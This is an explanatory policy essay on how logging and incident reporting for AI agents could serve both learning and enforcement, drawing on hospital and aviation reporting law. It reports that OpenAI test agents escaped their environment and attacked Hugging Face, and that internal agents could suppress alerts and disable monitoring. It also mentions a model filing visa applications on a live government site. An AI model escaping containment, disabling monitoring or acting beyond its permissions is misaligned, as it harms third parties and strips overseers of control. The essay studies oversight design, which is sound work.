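American medicine has a compromise in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, under which a hospital can send information about errors to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that studies them. Material the hospital prepares for this purpose and reports becomes "patient safety work product", which is generally privileged in lawsuits and disciplinary proceedings. The Act also bars the hospital from punishing someone for making such a report in good faith.

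The privilege does not cover medical records, bills or other original records, or information that exists separately from the safety system. If a nurse gives a patient ten times the intended dose and the patient sues, the privilege does not protect the patient's original chart, even if the hospital has sent a copy to the outside body.

| Evidence | Can the patient's lawyer usually get it? |
|---|---|
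| The chart and the settings stored in the drug pump | Yes, because they are original records |
| The nurse's own testimony about what happened | Yes, because the lawyer can question her directly |
| An incident report that state law requires | Courts have disagreed |
| Notes of an interview held for the patient safety organisation | No |
| The hospital's analysis, prepared for that organisation, of why the error happened | No |

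The dispute over incident reports arises because hospitals can use the same document for state reporting and for their own safety systems. In 2012 an Illinois appeals court refused to let a state regulator obtain medication error reports that the pharmacy chain Walgreens created for its patient safety organisation. Florida's Supreme Court ruled in 2017, in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida*, that reports required by state law were not privileged, even if a hospital had also put them in its safety system. Kentucky's Supreme Court had taken a middle course in 2016. A hospital that had met its state reporting duties could keep its safety system confidential, but if it had not, a judge could examine the material privately and release what the state required.

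The Act also restrains prosecutors more than Part 193 does. Before they can use protected material in a criminal case, a judge must examine it privately and find that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and isn't reasonably available elsewhere.

After an unstable approach, this compromise would let an injured passenger's lawyer see the recorded descent rate and flap setting, but keep the gatekeeper's interview notes and the monitoring team's discussion private. Airlines might dislike that. AVweb's lawyer noted that courts that protect internal reviews often protect opinions but not objective facts, which would leave flight data unprotected. But disclosing flight data threatens candour less than disclosing interviews, because pilots can't withhold the data.

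A volunteered report is harder to divide. If a pilot writes "I misheard the clearance", the admission is a fact, but the report may be the only record of it. A lawyer could ask the pilot about it under oath, but the Halifax case shows that pilots' testimony can leave important gaps.

The injured person may also need to prove that managers knew about a danger and ignored it, and the protected analysis may contain the only evidence. Marcus's approach at Cali offers a way to handle this, because it lets a judge read the analysis privately once the plaintiff has shown a specific need for it. Publishing de-identified accounts of what the organisation changed would also help the public without revealing who reported the problem.

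All of this depends on the original records being complete. If a hospital wrote little in patients' charts and put the details only in its protected analysis, patients would have a right to the facts but few records to find them in.

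## Would operators of AI agents log less if logs were used against them?

A company that deploys AI agents could leave gaps in its records as easily as that hospital could, often by changing a setting. No published study appears to have measured whether operators log less when regulators or courts can use the logs against them, so any answer has to be inferred from what operators stand to gain or lose and from how agents differ from aircraft.

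The closest evidence concerns what companies do after an incident. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, describes organisations burying forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of their own negligence. A company that would do this might also avoid creating the logs that investigators rely on. But a company sets up its logs before it knows whether they will help or hurt it, whereas by the time investigators write up an incident, it knows what they found and who might sue.

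Counts of public incidents can't settle the question either. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents, of which 285 were research demonstrations or responsibly disclosed vulnerabilities. The catalogue can't show how many events never became public so, as with pilots' reports, a falling count would not prove that agents had become safer.

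### What an operator can leave out

Regulators specify what an airliner's crash recorder must capture, but whoever sets up an AI agent often decides what its log will contain.

| What the operator can vary | A thinner version | What becomes harder to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Detail | The log names the tool but omits the request the agent sent to it | Whether the agent asked for the wrong thing |
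| Retention period | The operator deletes records after a month | Whether a rare fault has happened before |
| Reasoning text | The operator keeps only the agent's actions | Whether the agent misunderstood its instructions |
| Human approvals | The log shows that an action went ahead, but not who approved it or how quickly | Whether anyone had time to check it |
| Connected tools | The operator logs the agent's emails but not its database searches | What the agent had read before it acted |
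| Unapproved agents | Staff use agents on their personal accounts | Almost everything the agent did |

An operator can also keep a record of every action without keeping its content. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes a log that lists the agent, the model, the time and the tool, but replaces the request's details with a hash, a short code computed from the text. Someone who has the original text can check that it matches the code, but the code alone doesn't reveal the text. If an agent paid the wrong supplier, this log would prove when it had used the payment tool, but not which account number it had entered, unless someone had kept the original request.

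An operator that leaves even one tool out of its logs may be unable to find the cause of a fault. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer service agent that normally looks up a customer's past orders before giving advice. Sometimes the order system rejects the lookup because it has received too many requests, and the agent gives generic advice instead. An operator that logged only the agent's replies would see that some were poor, but would also need the order system's responses to see why.

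Penalising a model for its recorded reasoning can make that reasoning less informative, even if the operator keeps all of it.

Operators also have good reasons to log less. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a complete log is a valuable target for attackers because it may contain the whole task, the agent's reasoning and people's personal data. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that detailed records can expose what workers do, and rejects the assumption that more logging is always better. An operator that mainly wants to avoid fines can therefore say it is protecting privacy, and an outsider who sees only the logging settings can't tell whether that is true.

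### Missing records are harder to notice

If an airline lost a flight's data, other people would still know the flight took place. But an AI agent may take thousands of actions that nobody else observes, and deleting the record may remove the only evidence that they happened.

Operators have less control over what is logged when their agents deal with other organisations. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* describes a system in which an organisation that receives a request from someone else's agent records each action it allows in its own signed log. The agent's operator could delete its own record of the exchange but not the recipient's.

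A malicious tool, not just the operator, can remove records. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents use a simple log file that such a tool can overwrite. Engineers can prevent this with append-only storage, which lets software add entries but not change them. They can also compute a code, called a hash, from each entry and store it in the next, so that an altered entry no longer matches its hash. These methods protect existing entries, but they don't make an operator log an event in the first place.

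Operators have a commercial reason to log, because they need logs to fix faults. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) estimated from synthetic data that an operator could diagnose no failures without logs of the system's inputs and outputs, about 37% with partial logs and about 79% with complete ones. The benefit may be larger or smaller for real companies, but an operator that logs less to avoid fines will probably find its own faults harder to diagnose.

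### The company and the supervisor want different gaps

The supervisor who approved a change to a payments file after two seconds would probably prefer a log that left out how quickly she clicked. But if the agent had sent her 200 requests that day, she would want the log to include all of them, because they would show that she couldn't have checked every file.

Her employer may have almost the opposite interests. The two-second approval lets the company blame her, while the 200 requests suggest that it gave her an impossible job. If the company controls the settings, it can keep the approval times and discard the workload figures. Every remaining entry would be accurate, but a panel judging her conduct would lack the evidence it needed most. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without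 giving them the power to do it. Leaving the workload figures out of the log would make that problem harder to see.

Sometimes the company and the supervisor want to hide the same thing. If a regulator fined the company each time a supervisor approved something without reading it, and the company then disciplined that supervisor, both would be better off without a record of approval times. The company might also want to discard reasoning text in which the agent had noted a risk, since that text could prove that the company had been warned.

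The supervisor usually can't change what the system records, but she can change how she works. She could wait a minute before clicking "accept", still without opening the file. Or she could do the work with an unapproved agent on her own account, much as traders moved their conversations to WhatsApp. The company would then have no log of that work, even if it had configured its own agents to record everything.

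Since a promise not to punish binds only whoever makes it, the company and the regulator may both need to make one.

### The legal minimum in Europe

The EU AI Act sets a minimum for "high-risk" systems, which include many that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Three of its articles deal with logs:

- Article 12 requires these systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime.
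- Article 19 requires the provider, which is usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs under its control.
- Article 26 places a similar duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

Both must keep the logs for at least six months, unless other laws, especially on data protection, provide otherwise. They must keep them longer if the system's purpose requires it.

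These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date applies to systems that count as high-risk because of how people use them, such as in hiring, and the second to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

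Even then, operators will have a lot of freedom over what they log. Article 12 says that logs should help to identify risks and monitor the system, but it lists the required contents in detail only for certain biometric identification systems. Those logs must identify the people who checked the results. The Act contains no similar list for an agent that screens job applicants, so its operator might comply without keeping the agent's reasoning or the time each approval took. Many agents that write software or sort email won't be high-risk, so these articles won't require their operators to log anything.

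Operators in some industries need detailed logs to meet other duties. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) cites guidance from the American consumer finance regulator that lenders using AI must give applicants the specific, actual reasons for a refusal. In the financial deployment the paper describes, no agent framework could by itself produce the record needed to explain each decision. If one agent gathers documents, another interprets them and a third combines the results, a lender that logs too little may be unable to say why it refused a loan, and could get into trouble as a result.

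### When full logging pays

Suppose detailed logs save an operator $4,000 a week in fault-finding but also reveal lapses in supervision that lead to fines averaging $10,000 a week. Assume for now that thin logs save nothing and hide every lapse. The operator is then $6,000 a week worse off with detailed logs than with thin ones.

A regulator could fine operators for missing records. If it has a 10% chance of noticing them each week, a $60,000 fine costs an operator with incomplete logs an average of $6,000 a week. The fine would have to exceed $60,000 for full logging to save the operator money.

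The regulator could instead fine operators less for lapses they report themselves. If self-reporting cut the expected fines to $2,000 a week, an operator with full logs would be $2,000 better off, and the regulator wouldn't need to fine anyone for missing records.

Raising the fines for lapses could lead the operator to log less. If the regulator doubled them, so that the operator expected to pay $20,000 a week, the fine for missing records would have to exceed $160,000 to prevent this.

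In practice, thin logs rarely hide everything. A supplier complains about a missing payment, or another company's records show what the agent did. If some lapses come to light anyway and lead to the usual fines, an operator gains less by hiding the rest. Full logging pays when:

*fine for missing records > (expected fines that thin logs avoid − savings from full logs) ÷ chance that the regulator notices missing records*

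| Lapses that come to light even with thin logs | Weekly fines that thin logs avoid | Fine needed if the regulator notices missing records 10% of the time | Fine needed if it notices them 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | More than $60,000 | More than $12,000 |
| 30% | $7,000 | More than $30,000 | More than $6,000 |
| 60% | $4,000 | Any fine at all | Any fine at all |

Above 60%, full logging is in the operator's interest even without a fine for missing records. An operator whose agent pays suppliers may be in this position, because unpaid suppliers complain. An operator whose agent screens job applicants probably isn't, since a rejected applicant may never learn that the agent made a mistake.

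The example also treats the number of lapses as fixed. If the operator used its logs to fix problems, and this halved the lapses, its expected fines would fall to $5,000. If we again assume that thin logs hide everything, the fine for missing records would need to exceed only $10,000. However, an operator might keep logs that help with most faults but omit the most incriminating entries. It would keep some of the savings and still avoid many of the fines, so the regulator would need a larger fine for missing records.

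These figures are invented, and a real regulator would struggle to estimate them. But the example shows that punishment doesn't always lead operators to log less. Whether it does depends on how likely the regulator is to notice a gap in the logs, how often lapses are discovered in other ways, and how much the operator gains by reporting them.

### What thinner logs cost in learning

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a week and makes a particular error in 1 of every 500. Full logs will record the error about twice a week. If the operator drops 80% of its records at random, the error will appear in the logs about once every two and a half weeks.

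If an analyst needs five examples to recognise the pattern, full logs will provide them in about two and a half weeks. The thinner logs will take about twelve and a half weeks, and the agent will make the error roughly 20 more times in the meantime.

An operator that feared punishment would probably choose which records to drop. If the agent's worst errors got through when overloaded supervisors approved requests too quickly, the operator would most want to lose the records of those approvals. The remaining log would make the agent look more reliable than it was, and collecting more data wouldn't correct this.

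Deleting logs early mainly hides rare faults. At 1,000 actions a week, an error that occurs once in 50,000 actions will happen about once a year. An operator that keeps complete logs for only six months will rarely have two examples to compare.

### OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. People later used OpenAI's records of the incident both to learn from it and to try to hold the company responsible.

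OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July and published a 37-page account, *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on 26 August. The same day, researchers from two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They say that they spent a total of six days working at OpenAI and that, apart from exceptions they note, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

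OpenAI still influenced what the outsiders examined. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give the period as 26 June to 13 July. On either account, the review excluded earlier events.

European law would probably not have forced OpenAI to report the incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* explains that the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but only once a model is on the market. OpenAI said the main cause was an internal research model it had never released. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants a law requiring companies to publish what their engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did. Such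 a law would make more records available, but engineers might write their instructions more cautiously if they expected them to become public.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in its own report that it had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

Two weeks later, *Scoop* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation. He sent OpenAI 16 questions and called it reckless to have continued testing after the behaviour was detected, according to *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026). At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Hawley argued that AI developers should pay for the harm their products cause. METR's president, Chris Painter, asked companies and the government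 to publish more about such incidents so that others could learn from them. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that several senators supported Painter's request. If Congress adopted Hawley's proposal but left disclosure voluntary, companies would have more reason not to disclose incidents.

In October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, demanded documents about security incidents and safeguards from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. California's attorney general also subpoenaed OpenAI that month. The state sued on 16 November, four days after Public Citizen and three other groups sued OpenAI and four other AI companies.

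This sequence does not show that OpenAI's reports caused the inquiries. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the FTC started its inquiry before OpenAI disclosed the incident. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites OpenAI's statement that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The victim therefore had its own evidence, and OpenAI could not have kept the attack secret by logging less. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed for Public Citizen and the other groups, cites press reports for several other incidents.

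California did use information from OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the company told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had made only 27 of these cases public, according to *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* in the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP, which cites NBC News. Other developers might conclude that it is risky to be candid with a regulator if OpenAI volunteered the larger number, or that it is risky to have the records if OpenAI gave the number in response to the subpoena.

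The state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves, so a fuller record of incidents could increase the penalties. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the maximum would be only $400,000. But a court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

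Both sides have also relied on what OpenAI published. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the attorney general cited the company's October disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. An OpenAI spokesman pointed to the technical and independent reports as evidence of a "transparent effort" to deal with the problem. The state also complained that OpenAI's lack of transparency had concealed the full extent of its violations, so publishing less might not have protected the company. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on the claims.

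Nothing in the public record shows that OpenAI began to log less. It disclosed the problem with its monitoring in October, after the Senate investigation had begun, and in November published research on why more capable models are harder to supervise. But a company under subpoena generally has to preserve relevant records, so OpenAI could not safely have deleted its existing logs. If the case discourages logging, it is more likely to do so at companies that are not yet under investigation and can still change their logging settings without outsiders noticing.

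## How one set of agent logs could serve both uses

A company has less reason to limit what it logs if it knows in advance who may read the logs and what can happen as a result. However, Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed nine American industries and found that few reporting systems combine learning with punishment, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. They suggest that pursuing both could require separate systems. One agent log could still supply both systems if different people saw different parts of it.

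The rules would have to settle five things, and the three positions would settle them differently.

| What the rules must settle | Learning only | Enforcement | Just culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can link the log to a name | A gatekeeper | The employer and the regulator | A gatekeeper, until a panel asks for the name |
| What releases the name | A crime or deliberate harm | Any breach of a duty | Apparent recklessness or worse |
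| What the penalty is for | Switching off or altering the log | The lapse and the missing record | A reckless lapse or a missing record |
| What a self-report earns | Nothing extra, since the log already carries no penalty | A smaller penalty at most | Protection, unless the conduct was reckless |
| Who receives the data | A body with no power to punish | The regulator | A body with no power to punish, which sends the regulator summaries |

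### Five choices

Some agent software attaches the supervisor's email address to every event it logs. A company could record a code number instead and leave the list matching codes to names with a gatekeeper, as airlines do. A manager with a shift roster could still work out who was on duty at 2.05 on a Tuesday, so the gatekeeper could also withhold the clock times, which analysts rarely need. The gatekeeper could instead pass on the two figures they do need, which are how long the supervisor looked at the request and how many other requests were waiting.

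Security staff would reasonably object to code numbers. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 23 experts to work out what companies should report about attacks on AI agents, recommends recording whose permissions the agent used at each step. This helps to show whether someone got around the access controls. With code numbers, security staff could lock account 17 without knowing whose it was, but they would soon need to phone that person, so a gatekeeper would have to be on call. Supporters of enforcement object on the more basic ground that a supervisor has less reason to open the file if nobody can name that supervisor.

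The company also has to decide when the gatekeeper should release a supervisor's name. The size of the damage is a poor test because it depends too much on luck. A pattern of conduct would be fairer, such as approving requests within five seconds when few others are waiting, and analysts could look for it even in weeks when nothing had gone wrong. Once supervisors learned the threshold, though, some would wait just long enough to avoid it. The pattern is therefore more useful as a reason for the gatekeeper to call the supervisor in confidence than as an automatic trigger for disclosure. A panel could then hear the supervisor's explanation before deciding whether to release the name.

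A penalty for missing records fits all three positions, even the learning-only one, because it doesn't punish anything the log shows. It should fall mainly on whoever controls the settings, which is usually the company. Laws on data breaches offer some evidence that a duty to report can change behaviour. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari (2023), which found that making companies report breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1%. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there kept quiet even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

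A rule for agents would similarly need to define carefully what counts as a missing record. If it required only a record of each approval, a company could leave out the command that the supervisor approved and still comply. The penalty for missing records also wouldn't make the supervisor read the command. A fine for lapses might, but it would give the company more reason to hide them.

Self-reporting adds less when a machine has already recorded the event. The agent's log shows the supervisor's click, but she can add the reason for it, such as a screen that cut off the end of the command. She can also report near misses, which others may overlook because nothing went wrong. Protection makes most sense for this kind of information. Supporters of enforcement could fairly say that immunity for a lapse the log already proves gives up a penalty and gains nothing. In a survey that Wei and Heim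 cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to file reports if lawyers couldn't obtain them, although people don't always do what they say they would in surveys.

Finally, an outside body could receive the data. According to Wei and Heim, agencies without the power to punish generally run non-punitive systems designed for learning, and people may trust them more. NASA's aviation system is the usual model. But only 23 of 800 companies joined NASA's confidential reporting system for American railways, and some withdrew because they thought it ineffective. A neutral recipient is therefore not enough to bring in reports, and it also can't order anyone to fix what it finds.

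### Three thousand lost customer records

Suppose an online shop's agent requests approval for a command to delete duplicate customer accounts. The supervisor clicks "accept" after three seconds without opening the command. The command treats any two customers with the same address as duplicates, and the shop permanently loses 3,000 accounts belonging to housemates and relatives. Company rules required her to open every command, but she had 150 requests to review that day, which would have taken twelve and a half hours at five minutes each.

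Under a learning-only regime, analysts see the log with a code number instead of the supervisor's name. The gatekeeper phones her, and she explains that the agent had summarised the request as "remove duplicates" and that she had stopped opening commands weeks earlier to keep up. She keeps her job and the shop pays no fine, although its customers can still sue. The shop changes its software so that every deletion request shows how many records it would delete, and an outside body sends other firms a description of the fault and the fix. The next supervisor can safely write "approved unopened, queue too long", and probably will, but she has no more reason to open the command than before. The regulator also could not have fined the shop if it had heard the explanation and done nothing.

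Under enforcement, her manager and the regulator see the log with her name on it. She has broken a clear rule, so the shop warns or dismisses her, and the regulator fines the shop for poor supervision. Other firms read about the fine and learn that supervisors must open commands, but they may never hear about the shared addresses, because the regulator can prove its case without them. The next supervisor will open every command for long enough to show up in the log, and write "reviewed" beside it. If the shop still sends her 150 requests a day, she can't read them all, but the fine may persuade the shop to hire more supervisors, and then she might. The learning-only regime doesn't put the same pressure on the shop.

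Under just culture, a panel sees the log without the supervisor's name and hears her account through the gatekeeper. The panel might consist of a manager, a representative of the supervisors and an outsider. Nobody could have followed the rule at 150 requests a day, so the panel finds a system-induced violation and does not ask for her name. If she had received only ten requests and had recognised that the command might delete the wrong accounts, the panel could have found her reckless and asked for her name. It would also ask what her managers knew. If they had seen months of three-second approvals and had not reduced the workload, the regulator could fine the shop.

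Other firms would receive an account of both the fault and the workload. The next supervisor would make sure to record how busy she was, because that would be her defence. But if she skipped a check on a quiet day, she would have good reason not to report it. The shop would therefore learn much more about overload than about carelessness.

### Proposals for protecting AI incident reports

Several writers want AI to adopt aviation's separation of safety reports from blame. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) presents it as a model for robots. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) attributes a similar idea for AI to Chatzipanagiotis, who would separate incident reporting from liability and have independent investigators examine incidents. Customers who lost their records in an incident would still need evidence to claim compensation, so separating the report from liability is easier to justify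 if they can obtain the original log.

Pustozerova and colleagues cite Regulation 376/2014, the European law on aviation incident reporting, as an example of combining a duty to report with non-punitive treatment of those who report. They suggest a similar approach for Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. But the aviation regulation protects pilots and mechanics from punishment by their employers, whereas Article 73 requires the company itself to report. A close copy of the aviation rule would protect an engineer or supervisor who tells the company what happened, but it would not protect the company from the regulator.

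Pustozerova and colleagues also distinguish the evidence a company logs from the part it discloses. An attacker might cause a reportable incident to make a company reveal secrets in its report, so they prefer standard reports that use broad categories instead of free text. The online shop's report might read "deletion, human approval, 1,000 to 10,000 records". Nobody could identify the supervisor from that, but other firms also wouldn't learn about the shared addresses.

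*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, discusses a safe harbour mainly for outside researchers, who can face bans or legal action under developers' terms of service for testing a model. A footnote distinguishes this from protecting developers. Bommasani and colleagues also say that incident reporting systems may work better with safe harbours or other incentives, since compliance can be low even where the law requires reports, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. They don't specify which penalties a developer would escape, but they suggest that agencies could share anonymised findings with other developers.

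In August 2026 technology companies in the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations, published plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, members would report incidents and near misses in confidence, and no single vendor could control the findings. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, objects that nobody in the plan would have NASA's role. Participating organisations would run the exchange, and governments could only observe. Accascina wants reports to stay confidential and the lessons to be public by default.

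Pilots report to NASA partly because doing so earns them limited immunity. Justin Flores, a reader of the article, doubted that lawmakers would offer the same to AI companies. The exchange couldn't offer immunity either, since a private body can't waive a government's penalties.

Governments have also begun to ask for incident reports. According to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), Anthropic told the American government that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The White House's AI task force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put an official in charge of designing the disclosure process. Developers will want to know how the government may use what they disclose. In the same month, October 2026, Singapore's prime minister proposed a voluntary international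 pilot for reporting failures and near misses (EconoTimes, *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports*, 2026).

### What the law protects now

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to a state emergency agency. The law exempts these reports from public records requests, but it does not bar the state from using them against the developer. A developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million. The law's scope is also narrow. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that, according to state officials, the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting.

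New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. In the 2025 bill that Wei and Heim describe, developers would report safety incidents to the state's attorney general, whose office can also take companies to court. Developers would then be in much the same position as pilots before NASA began receiving their reports. Nobody has yet tested how the state or its courts will treat a report under the act.

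A company that reports a serious incident under Article 73 of the EU AI Act can still be fined for an infringement. The report may reduce the fine, because Article 99 requires authorities to consider whether the company itself told them about the infringement. The European Commission's draft guidance lists both early warning and accountability among the purposes of reporting, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), so a company can't assume that authorities will use its report only to learn from the incident.

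Other companies may not learn much from these reports. The provider of a high-risk system must investigate a serious incident, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds no specific requirement to report the result. A separate code of practice covers developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and Ezell and colleagues quote a 2025 draft that commits signatories to give the authorities a root-cause analysis. GovAI adds that the EU does not require an independent outside investigation in either case.

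The shop's 3,000 lost records probably wouldn't trigger Article 73, because an agent that tidies a customer database is unlikely to count as high-risk. Even if it did, the incident would have to cause one of the harms listed in the Act, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) explains that an infringement of rights counts only if it is significant and large in scale. European data protection law is more likely to apply, because it treats the accidental loss of personal data as a breach.

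If the supervisor had spotted the fault and rejected the command, Article 73 would not have required a report. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes a dispute over whether companies should also have to report near misses. Wider reporting could reveal problems that look trivial one at a time, but it would mean more work for companies and for the authorities that read the reports. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

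### Who would bargain for a gatekeeper?

Pilots' unions could demand gatekeepers because airlines needed their cooperation. Wei and Heim point out that the AI industry has almost no unions. Many people who supervise agents work in other industries, such as banking or health care, and some of them belong to unions. But if a supervisor without a union asked for a gatekeeper, her employer could refuse.

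Someone other than a union could do the bargaining. In Germany, elected works councils have a legal say over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, which would probably include approval logs. Elsewhere, a regulator could offer protection only to companies that let staff choose a gatekeeper, much as the FAA asks airlines without a pilots' union for a non-punitive policy. An insurer could also make a gatekeeper a condition of cover. But a regulator or insurer is less likely than a union representative to notice if a manager quietly passes over a supervisor for promotion.

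A regulator can take away a pilot's licence, so its offer of immunity matters to pilots. Most supervisors of agents have no licence to lose, so immunity from the regulator would matter little to them. They mainly need protection from their employers, which the European aviation regulation provides and the FAA's rule doesn't.

Pilots also share the danger with their passengers, while an agent's supervisor is usually not at risk when customers are. If she learns that approving an agent's actions in three seconds can lead to destroyed records, she may care about the people affected, but she still has a queue to clear. Information alone will probably change her behaviour less than it would a pilot's, so the company would have to do more, such as cutting her workload or blocking large deletions until a second person has checked them.

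An AI oversight body also has no equivalent of air traffic controllers, who can see an aircraft go astray even if the pilot doesn't report it, as Flores noted in his comment on the CircleID article.

### Should companies get the same protection?

The FAA's rule protects airlines as well as pilots. The main reason for an AI rule to protect the company as well as the supervisor is that the company controls the log. Wei and Heim, citing research on cybersecurity by Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), warn that firms may deliberately keep fewer records if they fear that lawyers will use them in court. Protecting only the supervisor would leave that incentive in place.

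But a company has a weaker claim to leniency. The online shop saved money by giving its supervisor a workload that made the rule impossible to follow. She could also lose her livelihood, while the shop might treat a fine as a cost of doing business. Wei and Heim also caution that if AI regulators cooperated with companies as closely as the FAA does with airlines, it could raise concerns that the industry had captured them.

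Protection for the company could depend on whether it acts on the faults it reports. Suppose the shop catches and reports a faulty deletion command in March but does nothing about it, and the same fault destroys 3,000 records in June. If the regulator can never use the March report, it can't hold the shop's own warning against the shop, but a regulator that can always use such reports gives the shop a reason not to make them.

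The FAA can withdraw protection from an airline that fails to correct a problem, but only for data it obtains afterwards. An AI regulator could go further and protect the March report only if the shop fixed the fault by an agreed date. Companies might then not report faults they didn't know how to fix. The regulator would therefore have to allow more time for those faults and accept a temporary safeguard in the meantime, such as a limit on how many records an agent can delete at once.
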